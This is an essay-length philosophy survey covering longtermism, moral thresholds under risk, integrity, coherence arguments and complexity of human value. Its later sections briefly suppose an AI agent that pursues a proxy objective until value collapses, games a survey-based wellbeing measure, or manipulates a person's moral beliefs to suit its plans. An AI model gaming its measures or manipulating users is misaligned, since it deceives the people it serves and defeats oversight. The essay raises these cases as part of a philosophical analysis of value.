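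Greaves and MacAskill reply that this sort of objection would rule out too many duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could hardly change any other person's prospects, and neither can one voter, yet at least some people in such positions have a duty to act. They concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Their reply therefore supports the claim that tiny benefits to many people can create duties, but not that those duties outweigh the duty to free Jones.

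Mogensen also thinks that benefits which change who will exist may not create the same obligations as benefits to particular people. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the example of climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious policy will change who those people are, yet governments clearly ought to act. This is a good reason to think that such benefits create duties, though they could still be weaker than duties to people who already exist.

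### Whether we have a duty to do the most good

In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Charlotte Unruh objects to the idea of duty behind the principle. Greaves and MacAskill seem to assume a general duty to do as much good as possible, with constraints and prerogatives as exceptions. Unruh argues that deontologists, who think that right and wrong depend on more than results, can deny that this duty exists. On this view, we must help others often enough, but we have latitude about whom to help and how.

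The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* distinguishes weakening the duty to promote the good from keeping that duty and adding permissions not to fulfil it. Unruh weakens the duty, which makes a difference even when helping requires no sacrifice, whereas someone who relies on a permission has to point to a sacrifice. On Unruh's view, a donor who prefers malaria nets to AI research needs no excuse, because she never had a duty to choose the better charity. Unruh adds that if sacrifices for present and future people both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the size of the future makes.

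Chappell replies with an example in which someone is drowning in a pond and your finger is on a button that will send a robot lifeguard. You don't press it, explaining that the rescue would not advance music, the cause you are committed to. Chappell thinks nobody is free to refuse for that kind of reason. He then adds a second button that supports the arts, and only the first button pressed will work. Some people may think you are now free to choose the arts, but that choice would be indecent if the lifeguard button would prevent a genocide instead of a single death. Permissions to follow our own interests therefore seem to weaken as the stakes rise.

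He also thinks Unruh gives too much importance to duty. A good person tries to choose well, rather than doing only the minimum that morality requires. Even if giving to the less effective charity breaks no duty, there may be much more reason to give to the more effective one.

The case of the two buttons makes unlimited latitude difficult to defend. But the button is sure to save people who already exist. The donor has only a tiny chance of protecting people most of whom may never live, so the comparison assumes that such chances can add up to stakes of the same kind. Chappell's point about good people also supports a weaker conclusion than some longtermists want. Greaves and colleagues argue that we are "morally required" to take up longtermist work, but a person can fall short of an ideal without violating a moral requirement.

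### Where a constraint gives way

None of this settles whether enough future lives could justify breaking a serious constraint, because the stakes-sensitivity principle does not cover such cases. Absolutists think nothing could justify it. Many other deontologists accept thresholds. They think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, but that killing one to save a million might be permissible.

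Suppose the threshold is a million lives. If there are 10¹⁴ expected future lives, an act that raises humanity's chance of survival by one in 100 million is worth 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁸ = 1,000,000 lives in expectation. It therefore meets the threshold, although there is a 99.999999% chance that it will make no difference.

Opportunities of this size may be common. Greaves and MacAskill suggest one in 100,000 as a lower bound on the chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an AI catastrophe. If smaller sums have proportional effects, $1 million has a one-in-100-million chance. If Oliver will inherit $1 million when his aunt dies, and will spend it all on AI safety, then on these figures the threshold permits him to kill her.

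Raising the threshold does not help much. If it were eight billion lives, roughly everyone now alive, and the future held 10¹⁴ expected lives, an act would have to raise the chance of survival by one in 12,500 to meet it. That would protect Oliver's aunt. But with the 10²⁴ expected lives that Greaves and MacAskill prefer, a rise of about one in 125 trillion would be enough.

The problem comes from using expected lives. If the threshold depended on the lives that an act actually saves, Oliver would almost certainly be doing wrong. But he can't know the outcome when he decides, and in the very unlikely event that his money saved humanity, the murder would have been permissible. A more promising rule would permit breaking a constraint only if the act could save a very large number of people and is likely to do so. That fits the usual examples, in which a bomb will certainly go off unless someone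 breaks a constraint. Greaves and MacAskill come close to this rule when they suggest that it may take "more than mere ex ante goodness" to justify breaking a serious constraint.

Under any minimum probability, an act just below the threshold gets no credit, however many people it might save. Wilkinson raised this problem for critics of longtermism, and it is serious for a theory that ranks prospects. It matters less for a rule about when we may kill, because such a rule can reflect what we must be able to say to the person we kill. Telling that person that we would probably have saved a million people is a better answer than saying that we had one chance in 100 million of success.

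The threshold also depends on who counts towards it. If it exists because people facing death have claims that can together outweigh the victim's, then on Frick's view people who would otherwise never exist have no claims to contribute. On the hybrid view discussed earlier, each of them might count for, say, a thousandth as much as an existing person. With eight billion people alive and 10¹⁴ possible future lives, the same one-in-100-million improvement has very different values:

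| Who counts towards the threshold | Value, in lives of existing people |
|---|---|
| All possible future people, in full | 1,000,000 |
| Existing people in full, future people at a thousandth | 1,080 |
| Existing people only | 80 |

Only the top row reaches a million. If only existing people count, Oliver would have to raise the chance of survival by one in 8,000 to reach that figure. The hybrid view protects his aunt if there would be 10¹⁴ future lives, but not if there would be 10¹⁸, because the improvement would then be worth about ten million. Leaving possible people out of the threshold therefore protects individuals more securely than discounting possible people does, and possible people can still count when no constraint is involved.

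### Strict priority and risk

Someone who rejects all thresholds might give persons strict priority, so that respect for their rights always comes first and other benefits only break ties. No number of expected lives could then outweigh the aunt's right. But strict priority has implausible implications when we are unsure whether an act will violate a right. An ambulance driver always has a tiny chance of running over an innocent pedestrian. If avoiding that violation has priority over every benefit, she may not drive, however ill her patient is. Courts could not convict anyone either, since there is always some chance that the defendant is innocent.

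Giving rights strict priority might not even keep the far future from dominating our decisions. If our first priority must be to minimise rights violations by anyone, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a future tyranny would outweigh every ordinary benefit to people today. To avoid this, the view has to give priority to each agent's duty not to violate rights, as Kant and Nozick did, but this doesn't solve the ambulance driver's problem.

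Absolute rules face the same difficulty if they apply whenever there is any risk. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith explore this in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their main example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and we can stop him only by shooting him. Shooting him is permitted if he is a murderer but forbidden if he is innocent and has not seen the danger, and we don't know which he is. An absolutist who refuses to shoot whenever there is any chance the skier is innocent can hardly ever defend anyone. Suppose instead that she permits shooting when the chance of innocence is below 5%. Two skiers threaten two separate groups, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Her rule permits each shooting taken separately, but if she shoots both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which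 is over her limit.

Michael Huemer generalises the problem in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010). He argues that a theory of strict priority may be irrelevant if it forbids only acts that are certain to involve a violation, because almost none are. If it forbids every act that might involve one, it may be absurdly demanding, because almost any act might. If it forbids only acts whose probability of a violation exceeds some cut-off, it can permit each of two acts while forbidding the pair.

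Some deontologists think that last result is a problem only for people who add up risks. They hold that a constraint protects each person separately, so each skier has a complaint only if his own chance of being innocent is too high, and nobody has a complaint against both shots together. This reply is natural for anyone who takes the separateness of persons seriously, but it is harder to accept for large policies. Exposing a million people to separate 4% risks of death would kill about 40,000 of them, and no simple order of priority takes account of that.

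The far future creates a further difficulty for constraints against harm. Unruh (2023), in *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences*, discusses an argument by Mogensen and MacAskill. Even a trip to the shops can affect who is born, and over the centuries some of those people will kill and others will save lives. Suppose we expect the trip to cause a hundred deaths in this way and prevent another hundred. For a consequentialist, these cancel out. But if causing a death counts twice as much as failing to prevent one, the balance is −200 + 100 = −100, and we should apparently stay at home. The obvious solution is to limit the constraint to harms that we can foresee or that follow fairly directly from our actions. The limited constraint would still apply to Oliver, who intends his aunt's death.

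### The charge that longtermism licenses atrocity

Thresholds are the background to one of the most serious public accusations against longtermism. In two essays, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that longtermists could come to justify terrible harms by appealing to humanity's potential. Torres quoted Bostrom, who described a disaster from which humanity might recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

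*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* objects that Torres left out Bostrom's next sentence. In it, Bostrom distinguishes the collapse of civilisation from an existential catastrophe, but adds that perhaps we should view both as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres also quoted Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk should be our first four priorities, but omitted the opening words that limit it to "standard utilitarians". In the full sentence, Bostrom is working out what utilitarianism implies, and the paper adds that he is not a consequentialist himself.

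The quotations are therefore poor evidence that Bostrom takes massacres lightly. But the arithmetic is worrying whatever his attitude. *Philosophy Against the Present* describes Bostrom reasoning from a conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström imagined a literal-minded president applying such a number after the CIA reports that an unidentified person somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. A nuclear attack that killed everyone in the country would save 10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁶ = ten billion lives in expectation and kill more than eighty million people. Torres also quoted Häggström's warning, and *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* reports that Häggström resented this because he supports longtermism.

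Longtermists have given several answers. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* points to their warnings against relying too heavily on expected value, their attention to uncertainty between moral theories, and the concern about suffering that brought many of them to the subject. Kieran Setiya, a critic of longtermism, grants in *The New Moral Mathematics* that effective altruists have a "bounded altruism" that respects other people's rights. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes the slogan "Revolutionary beliefs; cooperative behaviour", which MacAskill uses in praising an animal welfare campaigner.

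Greaves and MacAskill ask whether good long-term effects could have justified the guillotine. They think not, partly because something close to absolutism is much more plausible for constraints as serious as those against killing. They also think there is almost always another way to do about as much long-term good, since France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

The point about alternatives is true of most historical atrocities, but it gives limited protection. Oliver could earn a million dollars honestly and still kill his aunt for a second million, which would be worth as much as the first. A better practical argument is that nobody can estimate the effects of a murder to within one part in 100 million. If he were caught, the scandal could easily harm AI safety more than his money had helped it. A nuclear attack on Germany might likewise start a war that ends humanity.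 These are strong reasons against acting on such calculations, but they still depend on the consequences, so they would disappear if someone could be sure of getting away with it.

Individuals are therefore protected mainly by the constraint itself, which does not come from the case for the far future's value. Torres is wrong if the charge is that leading longtermists endorse atrocities. The danger is that other people will accept the estimates of the future's value without the constraints. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* gives a similar warning, that a radical version of longtermism could be extremely dangerous if people in power took it literally.

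### What it would do to a person's life

High stakes can also make demands on the person who acts. Bernard Williams gave an example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he has always opposed. If he refuses, someone else will take the job and pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Utilitarianism seems to imply that George should accept. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, because it treats the convictions he has built his life around as one more item in a calculation that depends largely on other people's choices. Longtermist estimates of what is at stake increase the pressure on George, since a more zealous researcher might slightly raise the risk of human extinction.

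In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen argues that utilitarianism seems to imply that duties to improve the long-term future override even duties to help people in extreme poverty. Philosophers have usually taken the theory to require large transfers to these people. On Mogensen's reading, someone who has organised her life around helping the poor might have to give up that work as well as her comforts.

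Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, turns this kind of worry into an argument for caring less about far-future people. He does not think distance in time matters in itself. If the whole universe froze tonight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, you would have just as much reason to buy a present for your partner's birthday tomorrow. He also does not think family ties or gratitude can justify enough of a discount, because we should care considerably even about living strangers with whom we have no such ties. His argument instead assumes that an objective list theory of wellbeing is true, and that life in the very distant future will be radically different from ours, in ways we cannot now imagine or control.

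His first reason concerns authenticity. In his example, Leah teaches Zen, but she finds meditation tedious and does not understand the philosophy she promotes. She feels at home only in her modern dance classes. Her life seems inauthentic because she acts for something whose value she does not appreciate. Riedener thinks we are in a similar position with future goods. Our descendants might perceive magnetic fields and enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around the audience. Even if we knew about schmusic, it would not move us. In fact we do not know what their goods will be, so we can only want their lives to go well in some unspecified way. Giving to Oxfam is different because, although we do not know exactly whom we will help, we understand the kinds of things that will make that person's life better.

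His other reason concerns meaning. Egan donates to a sperm bank, and Djamila uses the donation to have a daughter, Imani, whom she raises with great care. Imani's good life gives more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, even if he expected the child to be happy. Riedener thinks this is because Imani's friendships and her love of the accordion reflect her mother's character and efforts, whereas Egan's contribution to them was largely accidental. Someone who funds AI safety today is related to a person living in a million years much as Egan is to Imani.

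Longtermists can question both assumptions. Hedonists can care about future pleasure without knowing what will cause it. Even if there are many objective goods, future people will presumably still need safety and one another's company, just as cave painters shared our wish to make things. Riedener anticipates a version of this objection, arguing that if Arnold Schönberg's music unnerves you and you promote it only because it is art, your support is still inauthentic.

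That reply works better for exotic achievements than for misery. We can understand what it would be like for future people to live in fear of a tyrant without understanding schmusic, and we can oppose that as sincerely as we oppose tyranny today. Riedener's argument about authenticity is therefore weakest against attempts to prevent terrible futures. His argument about meaning still applies to those attempts, because our influence on whether such tyranny occurs in a million years would be very indirect.

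It may also seem self-indulgent to let a concern for one's own authentic and meaningful life affect how much one helps others. Riedener answers that such concerns at least support prerogatives, and that people who act authentically need not be thinking about themselves. He describes Kaya, an Eritrean politician with a gift for improving schools. She could do slightly more good by working as a consultant and donating to help animals on Chinese factory farms, a cause she has no connection to. She may stay in politics out of commitment to her fellow Eritreans and to girls' education.

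The question is harder when the other option would do vastly more good. Riedener recognises that a fixed discount on future people, like the one in the hybrid view, would no longer favour present people if there were enough future people. He therefore thinks that present people must sometimes have strict priority, whatever the numbers. He applies this priority to a person's life as a whole, because a rule for every decision would have the problems that strict priority has under risk. Kaya may have to make considerable sacrifices for the far future, but she cannot be morally required to treat everything she cares about as a tie-breaker. Limiting how much of their life a person must give to the far future does not require an exchange rate between present and future people.

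A limit on what morality demands of individuals applies less naturally to governments. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Riedener uses his argument to defend American aid to Ukraine, but a state, unlike its citizens and officials, has no life of its own to make authentic or meaningful. Greaves and MacAskill could also accept a limit for individuals. They think it implausible that rich societies, or the great majority of people in them, are anywhere near it today.

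## Simple objectives for agents and the many values of people

A state has no life of its own, but it has objectives, and its officials work better if those objectives are clear. It is less obvious that individual people need them too. The question came up on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, after Eli Tyre published *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* there on 22 June 2021. A commenter on the essay suggested distinguishing people from agents.

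On this proposal, people are only partly agents and have high moral value, whereas a dedicated agent might have little. Agents benefit from legible values, goals that others can read, check and act on, because they can then build complicated systems that serve much simpler objectives well. People need clear values less, especially in a world that agents manage for them. Those agents would have to understand what their civilisation values, but the commenter doubted that comparing a civilisation's values with an individual's makes sense. The commenter also suspected that making people into ever better agents would eventually destroy what is valuable about them.

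A housing agency, for example, works better if all its staff know that it aims to give every family on its waiting list a dry flat within a year. Rosa, one of its tenants, loves her brother, her garden and playing the trumpet. She has never ranked them and may never need to.

### Why coherence helps an agent

An agent's preferences are coherent if they fit together without conflict. The usual argument for coherence is that incoherent agents lose by their own standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, gives the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose Tom has these preferences and a slice of mushroom pizza, and will pay a penny for any slice he prefers to the one he has:

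1. He pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple.
2. He pays a penny to swap pineapple for onion.
3. He pays a penny to swap onion for mushroom.

Tom now has the slice he started with and three pence less, and he would pay to repeat the same trades. Philosophers call this a money pump. It can't happen to someone who gives each option a number, or utility, and always prefers the option with the higher number, because Tom's preferences would require onion to have a higher number than itself. Real people don't meet this standard. LessWrong's *Utility Functions* describes human drives as incoherent and humans as highly exploitable, though it says utility functions can be useful for modelling groups.

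Tyre doubts that going round in a circle is always a mistake. Someone might eat a great meal and then happily pay to be hungry again to enjoy another. One commenter replies that this person wants the pleasure of eating, and that a coherent strategy is one that buys it at the lowest price. That seems right, but redescribing what someone wants can make coherence too easy to achieve, since even a man who walks in circles all day is coherent if he wants exactly that sequence of steps.

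Another commenter points out that even if nobody sold Tom anything, he would keep switching from one option to the next while deciding what to order, and never choose. He would do better to treat the three as equal and look for a fourth he likes more. A housing agency with circular preferences among three heating systems might install each in turn, which could waste far more than thinking time.

The Dutch books in Tyre's title are a slightly different problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, they are sets of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 30% chance that his train will leave from platform 1 and a 30% chance that it will leave from platform 2, but only a 50% chance that it will leave from one or the other. He will pay 30p for a ticket that wins £1 if the train leaves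 from platform 1, and another 30p for a ticket that wins £1 if it leaves from platform 2. He will also sell a ticket that wins £1 if it leaves from either, for 50p. He ends up 10p down wherever the train leaves from, because if one of his tickets wins £1, he owes £1 on the ticket he sold.

*There are no coherence theorems* points out that arguments of this kind constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. It also says that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else choose options worse than others available to them. An agent must meet several conditions to count as maximising expected utility. One is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

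Sartre's student, whom Broome used to explain incomparability, does not meet this condition. He prefers a well-paid post in the Free French to a badly paid one but has no settled preference between staying with his mother and taking either post. He might therefore give up the well-paid post to stay with her, and then leave her for the badly paid one. Neither swap goes against his preferences, yet he ends up with a worse post than the one he gave up.

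The student could avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one he has already given up. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that once the good post is gone, the student has no reason to rule out the bad one, since it is not worse than anything he can still choose. But people often treat their past choices as relevant, for example when they keep a promise. The dispute matters for the worth of persons because a rescuer who thinks that persons have no equivalents will have gaps in her preferences like the student's. If the student's policy is reasonable, those gaps do not force her to act against her own values.

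### Coherent, legible and simple

Coherence, legibility and simplicity are different properties, although people often confuse them. Tom's taste in pizza is simple and legible, because three short statements that anyone can read describe it completely, but it is incoherent. A wine judge might rank wines with perfect consistency and be unable to explain how she does it, so her preferences are coherent but not legible. A tax code can be legible, because officials can look it up and apply it, without being simple. A man who wants "whatever my late mother would have wanted" has a simple objective, but it is not legible, because nobody can check it.

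Money pumps therefore give an agent a reason to be coherent, but not to have a simple objective. One participant in the discussion of Tyre's essay expects highly capable agents to behave as if they had simple utility functions, but considers this an empirical claim that the usual coherence arguments do not establish. Another points out that a market can be impossible to exploit even if it does not behave like a single agent maximising one utility function. A civilisation might likewise avoid going in wasteful circles without having a single ranking of everything it values.

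How simple an objective is also depends on whether it is about acts or outcomes. "Never lie" is a short rule about acts, but an equivalent ranking of outcomes would be complicated because it would have to depend on who lied and when. One participant adds that agents who follow such rules are more predictable and so easier to trust. Agents can therefore have values that are easy to understand without maximising any quantity, and a constraint may be easier to check than a total.

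### The case that human value is complex

In LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky argues that we would have to write down a great deal of information for an AI to do the right thing without learning anything more from human beings. He begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

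Many human values don't reduce to others, even when they seem to. Freedom usually makes people happier, but that may not be the only reason we value it. An agent that cared only about happiness and had enough power could get far more of it by making many brains and setting each to maximum happiness. If we object to that future, we must value something besides happiness.

Yudkowsky imagines trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human being living in a simulation. Each time, we have to add a requirement that did not follow from the earlier ones, such as that people's friendships should be real. He concludes that value has many independent parts and that no short principle generates them. He also thinks that value is fragile,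 because a specification that left out only one small part, such as the need for somebody to be conscious to live the good life, could lose nearly everything.

One of his arguments against a short principle is that most long strings of data have no much shorter description. This is true of random strings, but the dispute is over whether our values resemble one. An earlier version of the LessWrong page gives better support. It suggests that natural selection turned many different pressures into separate drives that now operate without reference to their original purpose. If so, we have no reason to expect our values to reduce to one thing. Even so, not all psychological complexity is relevant to value. How people become addicted to gambling is also complicated, and few people think a good future has to preserve that complexity.

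### What happens when an agent maximises a proxy

Suppose that a society's value depends on happiness and freedom, and that we have 100 units of resources to divide between them. If *x* units go to happiness and *y* to freedom, the value might be √(*xy*), which is zero if either gets nothing. For comparison, the last column shows the value if happiness and freedom contribute separately, for a total of √*x* + √*y*.

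| Happiness / freedom | √(*xy*) | √*x* + √*y* |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 70 | 45.8 | 13.8 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 60 / 40 | 49.0 | 14.1 |
| 90 / 10 | 30 | 12.6 |
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 10 |

If an agent starts from the first row and tries to maximise happiness alone, but has only enough power to move 20 units, it will produce the even split and value will rise from 45.8 to 50. Anyone watching would conclude that happiness is a good guide to value. If the agent then gains enough power to move the rest, value will fall to zero. A proxy can therefore work well for years and fail only when an agent pursues it with much greater power.

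In the table, an agent that divides resources 60/40 loses only 2% of the value, so it does not need to get the balance exactly right. Leaving out freedom loses all of the value if the two values multiply, but only about 29% if they contribute separately. So complexity alone does not make value fragile, and Yudkowsky also needs the claim that the parts depend on one another.

A simple limit can prevent most of the damage. If the agent has to spend at least 20 units on freedom, it will choose 80/20 and produce a value of 40. The people who set the limit need to know that freedom matters, but they don't need to know the correct formula.

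### Whether value could be simple after all

Even if our values are complex, the future that best satisfies them might be simple. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Wei Dai (2010) imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a far stronger desire to fill the universe with matter arranged for maximum pleasure. While the alien can't do this, he behaves much like a typical human. If he passed his values on to a powerful enough AI, it would create a very simple universe.

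Dai thinks we might resemble the alien, because most human desires are easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy and only a few keep growing. Suppose friendship, art and adventure can never be worth more than 100 points in total, while each unit of resources can produce one point of pleasure. With 100 units, pursuing only pleasure loses half the available value. With a billion units, it loses about a ten-millionth, so a simple objective could capture almost everything we want.

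Dai recognises that this works only if values add. If they multiply, as in the first formula, none can safely be left out. The argument also treats friendship as something a civilisation can have enough of. Someone who cares about each person separately will think every additional person needs friends, so the value of friendship would keep growing with the population.

Simple values can also have complex results. Natural selection follows simple rules, yet it produced forests and nervous systems. A society devoted only to pleasure might be full of music and conversation, if those were the best sources of it. But an agent with enough power would look for sources that used fewer resources, and the variety would disappear once it found one.

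Hedonists can accept all this and still deny that anything would be missing. They can say that Frankena's list records what people pursue, which may differ from what is good. The example of the proxy does not refute them, because it assumes that freedom is valuable in itself. Most people would not want their children to spend their lives as contented brains in a laboratory, but a hedonist can attribute this to unfamiliarity.

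A commenter on Dai's essay notes that the simple view of value fits well with moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. The commenter cites a survey in which 56% of philosophers accepted realism or leaned towards it. If moral facts don't depend on human psychology, the complexity of that psychology is weak evidence that the facts are complex. But realism doesn't require moral facts to be simple. Objective list theorists, for example, can hold that friendship and knowledge are each objectively good.

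### Total wellbeing as an objective

Total utilitarianism seems to have the kind of short objective that Yudkowsky distrusts. One commenter on Tyre's essay explains the theory's form by imagining a person-sized window that we slide over all of space and time. At each position, we score how well things are going for the person in the window, or zero if there is nobody there. We then add up the scores.

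Only the adding in totalism is necessarily simple. Each person's score can depend on everything in Frankena's list, so a totalist with an objective list theory of wellbeing can agree that human value is complex. But the sum leaves out anything that can't be seen by looking at one person at a time. Two people with scores of 9 and 1 count the same as two with 5 each. The continuous future, in which generations inherit one another's work, counts the same as the broken one if everyone is equally well off. And if five people recover from an illness while a sixth dies, the sum is the same whether the sixth died naturally or a surgeon killed him for his organs, provided the scores match.

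For a totalist, these omissions are correct, so the sum is a faulty proxy only if one of the rival views is right.

But even a totalist has reason not to give an agent this objective. The agent would need some way to measure wellbeing, and if the measure were people's answers to a survey, the agent could raise the measured total by persuading them to give higher answers. Another commenter compares relying on a single utility to throwing away a detailed map and keeping only the distance to your destination. You could tell that you were getting closer, but not that there was a cliff in the way. A totalist can therefore want agents to act on more information than the total.

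### What clear measures do to institutions and people

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes what happens when powerful institutions simplify the world in order to manage it. He explains how states introduced surnames, standard measures and land registers so that officials could tax, conscript and help people they had never met. In his best-known example, German foresters in the late eighteenth century began to replace mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, to get a steady income from timber. The first plantations grew well, partly because the old woodland had enriched the soil. Later ones grew poorly because the foresters had removed much of the life that kept the soil fertile. Villagers also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the accounts.

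The foresters measured the forest and then changed it to suit the measurement. Rosa's housing agency could do something similar. Its clear objective lets her complain if she has waited two years for a flat. But officials who count only dry flats might move her to one without a garden, across the city from her brother, and record a success. An agency with a clear objective can therefore put pressure on its tenants to have simple needs.

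Scott does not conclude that states should stop measuring things. A government cannot vaccinate children or pay pensions without knowing who lives where. He thinks the worst disasters happened when authoritarian states were very confident in their plans and the people affected were too weak to resist. He also stresses practical knowledge that people gain from experience and cannot easily write down, such as a farmer's knowledge of a particular field. If he is right, people can have good reasons for what they value without being able to make those reasons legible.

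The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version starts to guide their choices instead. For example, someone starts counting her steps to get healthier and ends up caring about the count. Nguyen also discusses the published rankings of American law schools. Applicants used to have to think about what they wanted from a legal education, such as corporate work, research or activism, but a ranking makes it easy to want the highest-ranked school without thinking about this.

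This is worse than an ordinary proxy failure in one respect. The foresters still wanted timber, so they could see that something had gone wrong when the trees grew poorly. A person who has come to care about the ranking itself may have no other standard left for noticing a loss.

However, clear goals are not always harmful to people. In *Games* (2020), Nguyen argues that games let us take on simple goals for a while and enjoy the struggle to achieve them. A chess player can try as hard as possible to win and then put the board away. Such goals are more dangerous when we can't set them aside because our salary or reputation depends on them.

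It might be better to design an agent to learn people's values from them than to write those values into its objective. Yudkowsky's thesis is compatible with this, since it rules out only writing down a simple list of the right results in advance. The agent's objective could be short and easy to understand, such as doing what its users would approve of, while the complexity remained in the users' values. This is probably the most plausible form of the proposal, because agents would understand a civilisation's values without replacing them with a formula.

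But an agent with this objective might find it easier to change what people want than to provide it. A commenter on Dai's essay imagines an AI that publishes a story to make him adopt moral beliefs that suit its plans. One reply is that this is bad if the story misleads him, or if most of the other arguments he could have heard would have led him to reject those beliefs. That is a reasonable test for deliberate manipulation, but value capture can happen without it, since the publishers of a ranking may only want to inform people.

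### Whether agency alone gives moral status

The proposal also implies that an excellent agent could matter very little. According to *Agents versus recipients* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantians think that persons are the only moral agents, meaning beings accountable for their conduct, and the only beings to whom we owe consideration for their own sakes. Utilitarians extend that consideration to all sentient beings. The two traditions would therefore disagree about whether we owe it to a being that could reason and act but felt nothing.

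People usually distinguish agency from feeling. In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) describe two dimensions along which people perceive minds, experience (such as hunger, fear and joy) and agency (such as planning and self-control). Respondents saw ordinary adults as high in both, and infants and animals as having experience without agency. Gray and Wegner connect experience with being a moral patient, a being to whom others can do good or harm. These findings are about how people see minds, so they cannot show which minds matter, but they explain why the idea of an agent with little moral value is easy to understand.

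Pursuing objectives is not enough to give something moral status. A company pursues objectives, but few people think that closing it down wrongs the company itself, in addition to its staff, owners and customers. A desire theorist might reply that an agent is well off when it gets what it wants, even if it feels nothing. But if pursuing a goal is enough for having a desire, the company has wellbeing too.

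Kantians have a better case, because they require more for moral status than the pursuit of a goal. Korsgaard requires the capacity to choose ends, and Bader the capacity to act morally. A dedicated agent that could not question its objective would fail both tests, but one that could reflect on its objective and reject it for moral reasons might pass, even if it felt no pleasure or pain.

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and can think and plan but have no pleasure, pain or emotion. He argues that they would still matter morally. If he is right, moral status does not require sentience in the narrow sense of pleasure and pain. The example does not show that agency is enough without consciousness, since the Vulcans are conscious. An agent without consciousness remains the hardest case, and someone who agrees with Kamm that we can act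 for a being's sake only if it has the capacity for sentience or consciousness will deny that such an agent has moral status.

We cannot, however, infer an agent's moral status from the simplicity of its objective. A sheepdog that cares about little except herding can still suffer. A nun who devotes every hour to prayer is as much a person as Rosa. Anyone who claims that a particular agent matters little needs evidence that it lacks consciousness or the capacities of a person, and its dedication to one task is not evidence of either.

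### Whether people should become better optimisers

Suppose Rosa decides to organise her life more rationally. She ranks her aims, finds that her brother's recovery from an illness matters most to her, and gives up gardening and playing the trumpet to spend all her time helping him recover. Whether she has lost anything valuable depends on what we mean by value.

If Rosa's worth as a person depends on whether she has certain capacities at all, as Muders thinks, it has not changed, but her wellbeing may have fallen. On an objective list theory, her life now contains fewer of the goods that make a life go well, and if those goods depend on one another, the loss could be large. A hedonist would say her wellbeing has fallen only if she is less happy. Both theories are about the value in Rosa's life rather than her worth as a person, so the commenter's suspicion about destroying people's value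 is much more plausible as a claim about how well their lives go.

Theunissen's account bases people's worth on their capacity to lead good lives. On this account, valuing badly does not remove that capacity, so ordinary ambition or a narrow career would not reduce anyone's worth. The account might support the stronger claim if training made Rosa unable to care about anything but a number, because that would damage the capacity.

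Some gains in coherence do not require a person to give up any of her values. If Rosa stops paying every January for a gym she never visits, she has more money for her garden and her trumpet. Becoming a better agent can help a person serve many values, as long as she does not resolve conflicts between them by discarding all but one.

Moral reasoning can narrow people's concerns in a similar way. *ricraz's Shortform* describes how ordinary concerns, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into a strongly utilitarian outlook. Rosa might notice that strangers with her brother's illness suffer as much as he does, and begin to help them too. Most people would consider that an improvement. But if she came to see her brother only as one of millions of people she could help, she would face the loss of integrity that worried Williams.

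There can still be good reasons to accept some narrowing. In 2021, the LessWrong commenter thought it was important to get as much agency as possible out of potentially effective people, because only humans could do the work, and expected this to change. A doctor in an epidemic may rightly neglect her friends for months because of what her work achieves for others. But that reason weakens if something else can do the work as well, and it doesn't imply that living this way is better for her.

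The same commenter was not certain that individual people would be among the most valuable things for a well-developed civilisation to create. Even if they were not, that would be a judgement about what to create, and the agents managing the world would still have no permission to neglect or replace the people already living in it.

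## Value lock-in and what it implies for individuals

Agents that managed the world for a civilisation could also stop its values from changing. William MacAskill warns of this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), his book about longtermism for general readers. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, quote his definition of value lock-in as an event that causes a single value system, or set of value systems, to "persist for an extremely long time". MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes before it cools. In ancient China, for example, philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought period, but by the Song dynasty the culture had become much harder to change. He thinks the world is now in a similar period, and that technology could end that period.

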